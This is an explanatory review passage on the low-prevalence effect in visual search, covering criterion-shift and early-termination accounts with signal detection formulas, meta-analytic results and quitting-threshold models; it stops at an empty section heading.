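# Why rare targets are missed: criterion shift and early search termination in the low-prevalence effect

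## What is the low-prevalence effect, and what are its two main explanations?

The low-prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Prevalence is the share of trials, or of real cases, that contain a target, such as a gun in a bag or a cancer on a mammogram. Someone who checks a hundred bags, fifty of which contain weapons, will miss some of the weapons, and will usually miss more if the same fifty bags are scattered among several thousand harmless ones.

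*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) recounts that radiology researchers first raised the concern and that psychologists who study attention took it up in 2005. Their motive was practical, because laboratory results might overstate how well professional screeners perform. A standard laboratory search puts a target in half of the displays, whereas breast screening in North America involves about three or four cancers for every 1,000 women, according to the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016).

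### A search trial, and the 2005 result

A laboratory search consists of hundreds or thousands of short trials. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) ran one version at Duke University, reported in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*. Each trial began with a cross in the middle of the screen. Half a second later, an array of 3, 6, 12 or 18 objects replaced it. The objects were grey, slightly blurred photographs of toys, fruit, clothing and birds, turned at random angles. On some trials, one of the objects was a tool, which was the target. Observers looked for as long as they liked, then pressed one key for "present" or another for "absent". The display then vanished and the next trial began. Most of the evidence on the low-prevalence effect comes from the answer and response time recorded on each trial.

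Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner published the founding experiment in 2005 under the title *Rare items often missed in visual searches*. Their observers searched for tools in cluttered displays that imitated the overlapping shapes in an X-rayed suitcase. Observers missed about 7% of the tools when a tool appeared on half of the trials, but about 30% when one appeared on only 1% of trials. They also answered "absent" faster when tools were rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner proposed that a long run of correct "absent" answers led observers to make their searches shorter and shorter, until they were giving up in less time than it took, on average, to find a target.

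A miss rate counts only the trials that contain a target, so having fewer targets does not by itself raise it. WBUR (2011), reporting on a talk by Wolfe, illustrated the effect in round numbers with 20 X-rays of bags containing guns or knives. A typical observer misses about four of them when they are mixed into a stack of 40, but eight or nine when the same 20 are mixed into a stack of 1,000.

The effect also occurs among professionals. Wolfe describes a study in which he and two colleagues gave radiologists 100 mammography cases, half of them with cancer, and also added 100 cases to a hospital's ordinary workflow over many months. In the ordinary workflow, where cancer was rare, the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, more than double their miss rate in the half-and-half set. Wolfe suggests that perhaps half of the errors in breast screening come from low prevalence, though he notes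 that the test cases were fairly subtle. Cytologists who read cervical smears and newly trained airport screeners show similar effects. However, Fleck and Mitroff point to a large radiological experiment from 2003 that found no significant effect of prevalence on readers' accuracy.

### Hits, false alarms and the two measures built on them

A search trial can end in four ways. If the display contains a target, the answer "present" is a hit and "absent" is a miss. If it contains no target, "present" is a false alarm and "absent" is a correct rejection. The hit rate is the share of target trials that end in a hit, so the hit rate and the miss rate add up to one. The false-alarm rate is the share of target-free trials that end in a false alarm.

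Signal detection theory, a statistical account of yes-or-no decisions, turns these rates into two separate quantities. It assumes that every trial gives the observer some amount of evidence for a target. The amount varies from trial to trial, but it is higher on average when a target is there, so the target trials and the target-free trials form two overlapping bell curves. The observer sets a cut-off and answers "present" whenever the evidence exceeds it. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. It measures how well the observer's answers separate target trials from target-free ones, whatever the observer's bias. The criterion, written c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the curves. A positive c means a leaning towards "absent", and a conservative shift is a move in that direction. With H for the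 hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate, and on the usual assumption that the curves are equally wide, the formulas are:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1.

Ten of the observers in Fleck and Mitroff's study worked under the ordinary rules, which did not let them change an answer. At 50% prevalence, their hit rate was 90% and their false-alarm rate was 0.70%. Both rates were lower at 2% prevalence.

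| Prevalence | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 0.70% | 1.28 | −2.46 | 3.7 | 0.59 |
| 2% | 69% | 0.06% | 0.50 | −3.24 | 3.7 | 1.37 |

The miss rate rose from 10% to 31%, but d′ hardly changed. By this measure, the observers could tell tool displays from tool-free displays about as well as before, but had become much less inclined to answer "present". However, this d′ estimate depends on very few false alarms. The false-alarm rate of 0.06% corresponds to roughly six false alarms across all ten observers in about 9,800 target-free trials. With twelve, d′ would have been 3.5, and the result would have looked partly like a loss of sensitivity.

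*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a low-prevalence condition and one near 50%. The criterion was about 1.8 standard deviations more conservative at low prevalence (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). The difference in d′ was 0.13 standard deviations, and its interval included zero. The direction of the criterion shift is hardly in doubt, but its size is less certain. Smaller studies tended to show larger shifts, so 1.8 may be somewhat too high, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

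Researchers in this field report misses rather than the percentage of correct answers because accuracy can rise even when observers miss a larger share of the targets. In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, observers answered about 95% of trials correctly at 50% prevalence and over 99% at 2% prevalence, but they missed three times as large a share of the targets at 2%. An observer who pressed "absent" on every low-prevalence trial without looking would have scored 98%.

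In medical papers, "sensitivity" means the hit rate, which falls at low prevalence, whereas in signal detection theory it means d′, which does not reliably change in the pooled evidence.

### Two explanations for one miss

The value of c describes how readily an observer answers "present" to a whole display, which may hold eighteen objects or a suitcase full of them. Quite different events within a trial could therefore produce the same shift in c.

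Suppose a baggage screener sees a gun in a bag but decides it is probably a hair dryer and lets the bag through. A colleague searches most of another bag, finds nothing and passes it without looking at the corner where there is a gun. Both errors are recorded as "absent" responses when a target was present. But the first screener had enough information to report the gun and required more, while the colleague stopped searching before seeing it.

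The criterion-shift account attributes the low-prevalence effect to misses like the hair dryer. It holds that when targets are rare, observers raise their item-level criterion, the evidence they demand before calling an inspected item a target. Demanding more evidence can make sense. Suppose guns are ten times as likely as harmless objects to produce a certain shape. If guns and harmless objects are equally common, an object that produces the shape has about a 91% chance of being a gun. If there is one gun for every 99 harmless objects, the chance is about 9%. An observer who wants to be right as often as possible should report the shape in the first case and pass it in the second. But Wolfe points out that a missed cancer or bomb does far more harm than a false alarm, so the policy with the fewest errors may be a bad one.

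The other explanation is early search termination, in which observers stop looking before they reach the target. Finding a target ends a search, but when there is none, the observer has to decide when to stop. Researchers call that point the quitting threshold. When targets are rare, almost every search ends with nothing found, and a hurried "absent" is almost always right. Observers can therefore lower the threshold and save time with few noticeable errors, but they miss a rare target when it is in a part of the display they haven't searched. Stopping early can also be reasonable. *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, an article in Scientific American, observes that nobody should spend much energy looking for lions in Minneapolis.

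The two explanations are compatible, because the same person can stop searching a bag sooner and also need stronger evidence before reporting a target. Wolfe and Van Wert included both in their 2010 multiple-decision model, and *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* (2026) still lists both as possible causes. It is still unclear how much of the effect each one produces and whether the balance changes from task to task.

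Fleck and Mitroff proposed a third explanation, a motor error in which the observer notices the target but has already pressed the "absent" key out of habit. Chan and Chan (2022), in *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, add the possibility that attention gives rare targets lower priority.

### How the effect differs from the vigilance decrement

Psychologists had studied missed signals for decades before 2005 in research on vigilance. The vigilance decrement is a decline in performance with time on task, which Norman Mackworth demonstrated in an early laboratory study in 1948. His observers watched a clock hand for an occasional double step, and Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, describe a robust fall in detections after the first half hour. The low-prevalence effect instead concerns how performance differs between common and rare targets, regardless of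 time on task.

The tasks also differ. Mackworth's signal was brief, and an observer who was not attending at that moment missed it. A suitcase image or a mammogram stays on the screen until the observer chooses to move on. Early search termination can explain misses only in tasks of this second kind, where the observer decides when to stop searching.

Rarity and time on task can still operate in the same session. Baddeley and Colquhoun (1969) varied both in one experiment. Observers saw a row of six disks every two seconds, and on between 2% and 36% of trials one disk was slightly larger than the rest. According to Klein and Feltmate's summary, hits and false alarms both rose with the probability of a target, and both tended to fall as the session went on. Sensitivity did not change over time. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) point out in *Beyond detection rate* that, in vigilance research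 generally, either lower sensitivity or a more conservative criterion can reduce the detection rate, so a drop in that rate alone would not have identified the cause.

Several findings suggest that the low-prevalence effect is not only the vigilance decrement. Half of Fleck and Mitroff's observers did the low-prevalence block first and half did it last, and the order made no systematic difference. In earlier experiments that mixed a common and a rare target in one session, observers missed the rare one more often, although their general alertness was the same for both. Chan and Chan found the same result in a continuously changing display. They also measured alertness separately, by asking observers to detect flashes, and found no difference between sessions with many targets and those with few.

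Lapses of attention may still contribute. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a T among Ls, with a target on either 10% or 50% of trials. After a quarter of the trials, they asked whether the person had been thinking about the search or about something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, especially when targets were rare. In the statistical model that best fitted the trials with a target, mind wandering alone accounted for the misses. But that model contained no link from prevalence to mind wandering, so it cannot explain why misses rise when targets become rare. People also answered "absent" more slowly when their minds had wandered, but faster when targets were rare. Dewis and colleagues favour a more cautious interpretation than their title, in which prevalence affects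 misses partly through mind wandering and partly directly.

### Why the choice of explanation matters

Each explanation predicts a different remedy. If screeners see the gun but dismiss it, a supervisor has to change what they expect or how much evidence they require before opening a bag. Extra viewing time would do little. If screeners never look at the part of the image that contains the gun, encouraging them to report doubtful shapes will not help. They need a minimum viewing time or a procedure that takes their eyes over the whole image. If the misses are motor errors, a button that reverses the last answer should recover most of them.

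The two remedies also have different drawbacks. A laxer item-level criterion produces more false alarms, so screeners open more harmless suitcases and clinics call more women back for biopsies they do not need. Longer searches take more time on every case, including the great majority that hold no target.

Wolfe and colleagues tested several such remedies in 2007, including forcing observers to answer more slowly, having two people search together, and mixing common targets in with rare ones. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, detection of rare targets improved only when they inserted short bursts of high-prevalence trials, with feedback on each answer, between long stretches of low-prevalence search without feedback. The bursts also raised false alarms, as one would expect if they had made observers more willing to say "present".

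## Do observers become less willing to report a target when targets are rare?

When targets are rare, observers report a smaller share of them but also raise fewer false alarms. According to the criterion-shift account, both changes occur because observers demand more evidence before reporting a target. Signal detection theory gives the criterion that an ideal observer would adopt, which depends on prevalence and on how serious each kind of error is.

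### The best criterion for a given prevalence

Take the two bell curves of the standard model, each with a standard deviation of 1, and measure the evidence, x, from the midpoint between them. Target-free trials then centre on −d′/2 and target trials on +d′/2. Let p be the prevalence, and suppose that only errors cost anything. An observer who answers "absent" risks a miss, and one who answers "present" risks a false alarm. "Present" is the cheaper answer whenever

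P(target | x) × cost of a miss > P(no target | x) × cost of a false alarm

By Bayes' rule, the odds that the display contains a target are the odds before looking, p/(1 − p), multiplied by the likelihood ratio. That ratio expresses how much more often target trials produce evidence of strength x than target-free trials do. For two normal curves of equal width it is e raised to the power d′x. Substituting this and taking logarithms gives the value of x above which "present" is the cheaper answer, which is the best criterion:

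c = ln[((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)] / d′

For an observer with a d′ of 2.5, the best criterion at 50% prevalence with equal penalties for misses and false alarms is 0, because the expression in square brackets is 1 and its logarithm is 0. At 2% prevalence, there are 49 target-free trials for every target trial. The logarithm of 49 is 3.89, and dividing it by 2.5 gives a best criterion of about 1.56. If a miss is penalized 49 times as heavily as a false alarm, the two ratios cancel and the best criterion is 0 again.

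| Prevalence | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best c | Share of targets missed | Misses per 1,000 trials | False alarms per 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 11% | 53 | 53 |
| 2% | 1 | 1.56 | 62% | 12 | 2 |
| 2% | 49 | 0 | 11% | 2 | 104 |

An ideal observer at 2% prevalence therefore misses well over half of the targets when misses and false alarms are equally bad. Keeping the criterion at 0 would catch about ten more targets in every 1,000 trials but add about a hundred false alarms. This would be worse overall if the two errors are equally bad, but better if a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm. In the second case, the conservative observer's errors do about three times as much total harm as the neutral observer's.

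The same arithmetic applies to breast screening, where there are three or four cancers per 1,000 women. A neutral criterion is best only if a missed cancer does roughly 285 times as much harm as a needless recall. Someone who thinks the ratio is 1,000 should want radiologists to lean towards "present", while someone who thinks it is 50 should want them to lean towards "absent" and accept the extra misses.

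Because d′ is in the denominator, a lower d′ also raises the best criterion when targets are rare. An observer who can barely tell targets from harmless objects has little evidence and should rely more on the base rate. With a d′ of 1, and misses and false alarms weighted equally, the best criterion at 2% prevalence is 3.9. An observer who adopted it would report about one of every 3,000 targets.

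### Observers shift less than the formula prescribes

Real observers shift their criterion in the direction the formula prescribes. In Fleck and Mitroff's search for tools, c rose by 0.78 when prevalence fell from 50% to 2%. With their observers' d′ of 3.7 and equal costs, the formula gives a rise of 1.05, from 0. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the hit rate fell from 58% to 40% when prevalence fell from 50% to 10%, and the share of target-free displays that observers correctly rejected rose from 98% to 99.6%. Those averages imply that c rose from about 0.93 to about 1.45, a shift of roughly 0.5, which is little more than half of what the formula prescribes for equal costs.

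In both experiments, observers shifted their criterion too little but still ended up more conservative than the ideal, because they leaned towards "absent" from the start. A crowded display may account for some of that initial bias, since missing targets that the observer never looked at also raises c. The observers may also have considered false alarms worse than misses, since nobody had told them otherwise.

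Zhang and Houpt, in *Searching with or without probability*, removed the second uncertainty by assigning points to each outcome. Twenty observers searched at prevalences of 10%, 35%, 65% and 90%. Under the neutral scheme, a correct answer earned 1 point and an error lost 50. Under the penalty scheme, a hit earned 100 points and a miss lost 900, while the points for target-free displays stayed the same. A hit therefore scored 1,000 points more than a miss, and a correct rejection scored 51 more than a false alarm. At 10% prevalence, an observer with a d′ of 2.5 should adopt a criterion of about 0.88 under the neutral scheme and −0.31 under the penalty scheme. The negative criterion means that the observer should lean towards answering "present", even though nine displays in ten contain no target.

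The penalty led observers to report more targets, but their criteria remained more conservative than optimal. Although the experiment was small, it bears directly on whether the shift is rational. Because the payoffs were fixed in points, observers lost points by remaining too conservative, and their conservatism cannot be explained as a sensible response to consequences the experimenters had overlooked. In recognition memory experiments, people also adjust their criterion too little when the share of previously seen items changes.

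### The baggage-search experiments of 2007

The displays in the 2005 experiment were poorly suited to measuring a criterion because observers hardly ever made false alarms. For their 2007 paper, *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, Wolfe and colleagues built a more realistic task. They laid X-ray images of objects over X-ray images of empty bags, so that the contents overlapped as in a packed suitcase. Observers looked for guns and knives. The images were ambiguous enough that observers mistook harmless objects for weapons fairly often, which made both d′ and c measurable.

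When Wolfe and colleagues lowered prevalence from 50% to 2%, misses rose considerably and false alarms fell, while sensitivity changed little. If observers had merely become worse at telling weapons from hair dryers, they should have made more false alarms on harmless bags, or at least no fewer. Wolfe and colleagues concluded that the main effect of low prevalence was a conservative criterion shift.

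Another result from the same paper seemed to Wolfe and colleagues to count against simple haste. According to Godwin (2009), they grouped observers into pairs and showed both members of a pair the same bags in separate sessions. At low prevalence, the two tended to miss the same weapons. If each had missed 40% of the weapons at random, both would have missed a given weapon only 16% of the time. Like Wolfe and colleagues, Godwin reasons that people who answer fast and carelessly would not have missed the same weapons so often, whereas two people who demand strong evidence would both reject the weapons that look least like weapons.

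Misses shared by both observers in a pair rule out random carelessness but not early termination. They show that some weapons are harder than others, but a weapon can be hard to find as well as hard to recognise. Two people who both stop searching early will both tend to miss a faint knife in a corner, because both look first at the objects that stand out.

If the criterion follows prevalence, it should become more liberal when targets are very common. Wolfe and Van Wert tested this in 2010 with the same kind of bags. At 98% prevalence, observers missed almost no targets, but they raised false alarms on 58% of the harmless bags, compared with 18% at 50% prevalence. Their criterion shifted from roughly neutral at 50% to markedly liberal at 98%, while d′ again stayed about the same.

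### Whether d′ measures sensitivity properly in these tasks

The claim that sensitivity stays constant depends on the formula for d′, which assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, argue that the widths differ. They test this by plotting z(H) against z(F) for the same observers at several criteria. If the curves are equally wide, a pure criterion shift moves the point along a line with a slope of 1, and d′ stays the same. The averages from the 2007 baggage experiments seem to lie on a line with a slope of about 0.6, and three later papers reported similar slopes. A slope below 1 means that the evidence varies more on target trials than on target-free trials, perhaps because some weapons are much easier to recognise than others.

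On a line with a slope of 0.6, an observer who becomes more conservative will appear to gain sensitivity. Suppose the false-alarm rate falls from 20% to 5%. Then z(F) falls by 0.80 but z(H) by only 0.48, and d′ rises by 0.32 although the observer's ability has not changed. Sterchi and colleagues recommend an alternative measure that allows for the slope, s:

dₐ = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

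Thirty-one professional airport screeners inspected bags once in their normal manner and once under an instruction to report targets more liberally. Under the liberal instruction, d′ fell, while dₐ with a slope of 0.6 stayed constant, as a proper measure of sensitivity should. Eye tracking indicated that the instruction changed the screeners' decisions but not how often they failed to look at the target. Screeners can therefore shift their criterion while searching in much the same way, at least when asked to. In a second experiment, 124 screeners rated their confidence in each answer, and these ratings gave a slope of 0.5.

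This correction supports the criterion account of the 2007 experiments, because hits and false alarms fell together along a single line, as they should if only the criterion moved. But it casts some doubt on studies in which d′ stayed exactly flat. If a conservative shift should raise d′, an unchanged d′ may mean that sensitivity fell. With a slope of 0.6, Fleck and Mitroff's averages give a dₐ of 3.3 at 50% prevalence and 3.0 at 2%, whereas the ordinary formula gives 3.7 for both. This loss may not be real, because nobody has shown that the slope for X-rayed bags also holds for grey photographs of toys. However, a loss like this would be expected if observers took in less of each display at low prevalence.

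Some studies report that sensitivity also changes with prevalence. Miyazaki (2015), in *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*, found that sensitivity changed, but far less than the criterion did.

Separating sensitivity from the criterion also helps explain why the large radiological experiment of 2003 found no significant effect of prevalence on accuracy. Gur and colleagues had 14 radiologists rate their confidence, from 1 to 100, that a chest image showed an abnormality, at prevalences from 2% to 28%. They measured accuracy as the area under the curve that relates hits to false alarms across all possible cut-offs. That area reflects sensitivity and doesn't depend on where a reader places the cut-off, so the criterion account predicts the null result. The account explains less well why readers were more confident that an abnormality was present when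 abnormalities were rarer, since a conservative shift should make them less confident.

### The 2026 meta-analysis

Single experiments of this kind are small, so pooling them gives the best estimate of the shift. Caruso and colleagues screened 1,948 articles and found most of the included studies among papers that cite the 2005 experiment or an earlier meta-analysis. They kept published experiments that compared a low prevalence, between 1% and 30%, with one between 40% and 60%, and from which they could calculate both d′ and c. This left 62 comparisons, with tasks ranging from finding a T among Ls to reading medical images.

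They expressed each comparison as a Hedges' g, which is the difference between the two conditions' means divided by the standard deviation of observers' scores, with a correction for small samples. They subtracted the low-prevalence mean from the medium-prevalence mean, so the conservative shift appears as a negative g, −1.80. The g of 0.13 for sensitivity has a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.37.

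A g of −1.80 expresses the shift in standard deviations, not in units of c. If the criteria of different observers have a standard deviation of 0.4, for instance, it corresponds to a shift in c of about 0.7, close to the shift in Fleck and Mitroff's averages. A g of this size is still very large by the usual standards of psychology.

Caruso and colleagues also calculated prediction intervals, which estimate where the result of a new study would fall. The interval for the criterion runs from −3.50 to −0.10, so a new experiment should find a conservative shift, but its size could be anything from very large to barely detectable. The interval for sensitivity runs from −0.66 to 0.92, so individual studies may well find a gain or a loss.

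Two features of the experiments went with larger shifts:

- **Trial-by-trial feedback.** Experiments that told observers after each answer whether it was right had shifts larger by 0.97 (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 1.86) than experiments without feedback. The likely reason is that a steady run of confirmed "absent" answers teaches observers how rare the targets are. Summaries after each block of trials made no reliable difference, but all six estimates for them come from one publication.
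- **The prevalence gap.** Each additional percentage point between the two conditions went with a shift larger by 0.054. A gap of 48 points would thus produce a shift about 1.0 larger than a gap of 30 points. Feedback did not alter this relationship.

Image type, observer expertise and the time limit on each trial made no reliable difference, although too few experiments used simple shapes to assess them properly.

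The finding on feedback matters in practice because baggage screeners and radiologists seldom learn at once whether an "absent" answer was right. Laboratory experiments with constant feedback may therefore exaggerate the shift that occurs at work. But the estimate is imprecise. Caruso and colleagues ran 24 of these tests and two were significant, when chance alone would produce about one. They had predicted both results, and direct experiments on feedback had similar results, so the finding deserves more trust than the statistics alone would justify.

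The effect of the prevalence gap is roughly what the formula for the best criterion predicts, but the shape of the relationship is uncertain. In the formula, the shift depends on the logarithm of the odds, so it should grow steeply as prevalence approaches zero. Lowering prevalence from 10% to 2% adds only 8 percentage points to the gap but raises the ideal shift by more than three quarters. Caruso and colleagues describe the relationship as approximately linear, but most of their low-prevalence conditions lie between 2% and 5%, and a curve is hard to distinguish from a straight line over so short a range.

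### How far the pooled estimate can be trusted

The clearest warning sign is that smaller studies tend to show larger shifts. Caruso and colleagues tested for this pattern with a version of Egger's regression and found it for the criterion (p = 0.013) but not for sensitivity. One explanation is publication bias, since a small study with a weak result is less likely to be published. Caruso and colleagues think it more likely that the smaller studies used tasks that produce larger shifts. We can't tell from their data which explanation is right, and both may be. Even so, it would take an implausible number of unpublished studies that found no shift to reduce an effect of this size to zero.

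A second problem is that some eligible comparisons had no usable data. If researchers who found little effect were less likely to report their signal detection measures in full, the average is too high. On the other hand, when a study tested the same people at both prevalences but did not report how their scores correlated, Caruso and colleagues treated the two sets of scores as independent, which they say understates the effect.

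Correcting for perfect scores can also bias the estimated criterion shift. The function z is infinite at 0% and 100%, so researchers have to replace these rates with less extreme ones. Where they had raw data, Caruso and colleagues used a common rule that replaces a rate of 0 with 1/(2N) and a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of trials behind the rate. At low prevalence, N is small for targets and often large for target-free displays, so the rule changes the two rates by different amounts. For an observer who makes no errors, it gives a c of 0 in 200 trials at 50% prevalence and 0.66 in 1,000 trials at 2%. This is a sizeable conservative shift with no change in behaviour. Only some of the data contained perfect scores, and the rule does not explain the rise in raw miss rates. But it is a reason to treat the size of the pooled shift as less certain than its confidence interval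 implies.

Caruso and colleagues also did not pool response times or any other measure of when observers stopped searching in their meta-analysis, although they describe the quitting threshold in their introduction. They therefore cannot say how much of the shift in c comes from a change in how much evidence observers require to call an item a target, and a shorter search could have produced part of it.

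### The earlier meta-analysis

The previous synthesis, Todd Horowitz's *Prevalence in visual search: From the clinic to the lab and back again* (2017), covered 37 effects from 13 publications and reached the same main conclusion, a large shift in criterion without a dependable change in sensitivity. Only seven publications appear in both analyses. The agreement is more impressive because the 2026 result rests mostly on experiments that Horowitz did not include.

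Horowitz found smaller conservative shifts in searches of simulated baggage than in searches for simple shapes. Caruso and colleagues expected to confirm this but did not. They suggest that the results differ because of the statistical methods. Effects from one publication usually share a laboratory and a task, and sometimes the same observers, so they are not independent evidence. The 2026 analysis corrects for this, but Horowitz describes no such correction, so a few publications with many effects each could have created an apparent difference between types of image. The two analyses also drew on different experiments, and Caruso and colleagues could not obtain data from all of Horowitz's studies. The newer analysis includes few shape experiments, so it remains unclear whether shifts are larger for simple shapes. Horowitz did not examine feedback.

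### Conservative shifts when there is nothing to search

Some of the most direct evidence for a change in the criterion comes from tasks that show one item at a time, because observers cannot miss a target by ending the search before they reach it. Caruso and colleagues review several such experiments. Observers became less willing to call a blood cell cancerous when cancerous cells were rare, and this held for experts as well as novices. Observers who compared photographs of unfamiliar faces missed more mismatches when mismatches were rare. In both tasks, the shift appeared only when the experimenters gave feedback. Without feedback, some classification experiments have found the reverse, with observers broadening a category as its members became rare.

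So a conservative shift can occur without early stopping. This may not mean that observers are less willing to report a target, because the criterion c does not distinguish reluctance to answer "present" from a change in how the evidence itself looks. Trueblood (2019) separated the two with a model in which noisy evidence builds up over time from a starting point until it reaches a boundary for one answer or the other. The model used a neural network's estimate of how target-like each image was. Prevalence could move the starting point closer to one boundary, which is a response bias, or shift the evidence from every image in the same direction, which Trueblood calls a perceptual bias.

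As usual, the standard analysis showed a change in criterion but not in sensitivity. In the model, this change reflected response bias in novices and perceptual bias in experts. If that is right, novices start out inclined towards the common answer, while experts take each image as weaker evidence for a target than they would if targets were common. Telling observers to report doubtful cases more freely might then help experts less, because fewer cases would seem doubtful to them.

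## Do observers stop searching sooner when targets are rare?

Giving up too soon can make people miss a target when they search a suitcase, but not when they judge one blood cell at a time. In the 2005 experiment that established the low-prevalence effect, observers answered "absent" faster when the tools they were looking for were rare, which suggests that they gave up earlier. To interpret that speed, researchers first needed an account of how people end a search when they have found nothing.

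### How an empty search ends

According to Wolfe, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Mixing it up*, people do not check every item before answering "absent", even when they look for a T among Ls, a task in which they probably have to examine the letters one by one. Early experiments suggested that observers did check every item, because each item added to a display lengthened target-absent searches about twice as much as target-present ones. This ratio would be expected if observers check all the items when there is no target and, on average, half of them when there is one. But Becker, Rodriguez and Pontious (2022), in *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times*, recount that later studies questioned both the ratio and the conclusion drawn from it. It isn't even clear what checking everything would mean in a natural scene, where someone looking for a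 coffee mug at a picnic does not inspect each leaf of a tree.

Continuing a search is less worth the time when targets are rare. Suppose a display holds 20 items, and an observer checks them in random order, never checks one twice and always recognises the target. At 50% prevalence, the first item has a 2.5% chance of being the target. If the first ten checks find nothing, the eleventh item has a 3.3% chance. At 2% prevalence, the chance is about 0.1% at both points, so halfway through the display, the next check is about 33 times less likely to find the target than at 50% prevalence.

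Rarity makes each check less worthwhile, but rarity alone does not explain why people stop partway. In this example, the chance of success never falls as the search goes on, so an observer who thought the first item worth checking should check all 20. Stopping partway makes more sense when observers check the most likely items first, because the remaining items become less and less promising.

Guided Search, Wolfe's long-running model of visual search, assumes that observers stop searching sooner when targets are rare. In the model, a quick first look at the whole display gives each item an activation, which is higher the more the item resembles the target. Observers then attend to the items one at a time, starting with the one with the highest activation. *Distractor Dwelling, Skipping, and Revisiting* explains that when the target looks very different from everything else, only the target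 has a high activation, so observers can skip most of the other items. When the other items resemble the target, several items have about equally high activations, and observers have to check more of them.

### Chun and Wolfe's rule for giving up

Marvin Chun and Jeremy Wolfe added a stopping rule to this model in 1996. They proposed that observers inspect only items whose activation exceeds a cut-off, and that they adjust the cut-off after each trial. Observers raise it after a correct "absent" answer, so fewer items qualify for inspection, and lower it after a miss, so more items qualify. The quitting threshold moves in the opposite direction, falling a little after each success and rising after a miss.

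Response times fit this rule. Becker and colleagues describe a saw-tooth pattern in Chun and Wolfe's data, in which "absent" answers gradually sped up over a run of successes and then slowed sharply after a miss. According to *Efficient search termination without task experience*, the rule fits data from hundreds of trials very well and does not require observers to know anything about the task beforehand.

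The rule also explains why a long run of correct "absent" answers makes searches shorter. At 50% prevalence, an observer who misses 10% of targets will, in 20 trials, miss one target and give about ten correct "absent" answers. For the threshold to remain stable overall, a miss must raise it about ten times as much as a correct "absent" answer lowers it. If prevalence then falls to 2% and the miss rate stays the same, the observer misses only one target in 500 trials and gives 490 correct "absent" answers. The threshold therefore falls, searches become shorter, and the observer starts to miss a larger share of targets.

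The threshold settles when its increases and decreases balance. Leaving false alarms aside, that happens when

miss rate = ((1 − p)/p) × (d/u)

where p is the prevalence, d is the decrease after a correct "absent" answer and u is the increase after a miss. If u is ten times d, the miss rate is 10% at 50% prevalence, 40% at 20% prevalence and 100% at about 9% prevalence. Below that, the threshold would keep falling even if the observer missed every target.

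Real observers do much better than this. In Fleck and Mitroff's search for tools, they missed 10% of targets at 50% prevalence and only 31% at 2%. The rule correctly predicts more misses when targets are rare, but with steps of fixed size it predicts far too large an increase. Either the steps change when targets are rare, or something else keeps the threshold from falling so far.

Another difficulty is that observers cannot raise the threshold after a miss unless they know they missed something. In a laboratory, experimenters can tell them after every trial. But as Becker and colleagues point out, someone who fails to find scissors in a drawer usually concludes that they aren't there.

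If people tune one threshold from trial to trial, it should often be wrong when easy and hard searches are mixed at random. In the first experiment in *Mixing it up*, 36 people did four kinds of search in separate blocks of 100 trials, then 400 trials with all four mixed together. Mixing did not make them slower or less accurate. They were faster in the three harder searches, probably because the mixed trials always came second, after practice. Practice could also have hidden a small harmful effect of mixing, but the four later experiments found no qualitative change either. Wolfe and colleagues conclude that the results challenge simple adaptive models. People may keep a separate threshold for each task, or begin with a rough idea of how long a search should take and refine it. They cite a 2022 study by Mazor and Fleming, in which people looking for a red dot could stop efficiently when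 all the dots were blue, without any training.

Moran, Zehetleitner and colleagues (2013) proposed a rival stopping rule in their competitive guided search model. A "quit unit" competes with the items in the display for selection, and the search ends when the unit is selected. Activity in the map of salient items inhibits the unit. They designed the model to reproduce the whole distribution of response times, which earlier models had failed to do even when they predicted the averages correctly. In such a model, rare targets could shorten searches by making the quit unit more likely to be selected, without any fixed limit on the number of items inspected.

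### What happens to response times when targets are very common

If observers give up sooner when targets are rare, they should search longer when targets are very common. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) tested this in two experiments in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*. Scientific American's *Tumors and concealed weapons beware* reports two dozen participants. In the first experiment, observers searched simulated baggage at 98% prevalence and raised false alarms on 58% of harmless bags.

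Wolfe and Van Wert wanted to test a simpler explanation of the low-prevalence effect, that observers trade accuracy for speed. When "absent" is nearly always right, observers might get used to giving that answer quickly and so miss targets. By the same reasoning, observers who find a weapon in nearly every bag should get used to answering "present" quickly and so raise false alarms.

False alarms on harmless bags rose, as this explanation predicts, but the usual "present" answers did not become faster, and the rare "absent" answers became much slower. A habit of pressing the common key quickly therefore cannot explain the results at both ends of the prevalence range.

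A change in the quitting threshold explains the response times better. Observers answer "present" when they find a weapon, and being willing to search longer does not help them find it sooner. They answer "absent" when they give up, so a higher threshold delays that answer. This account still includes a speed-accuracy trade-off, since observers who stop sooner will miss more. The experiment rules out only the simpler version of that trade-off, in which the more common answer becomes fast and careless.

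In the second experiment, Wolfe and Van Wert varied prevalence in a sine wave over 1,000 trials. Observers' criterion and target-absent response times followed prevalence with some delay, but their sensitivity and target-present response times did not. Because the same people searched throughout, differences between groups cannot explain the result. Practice and fatigue cannot easily explain it either, since their effects should change steadily over a session, whereas target-absent times rose and fell with prevalence.

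### The multiple-decision model

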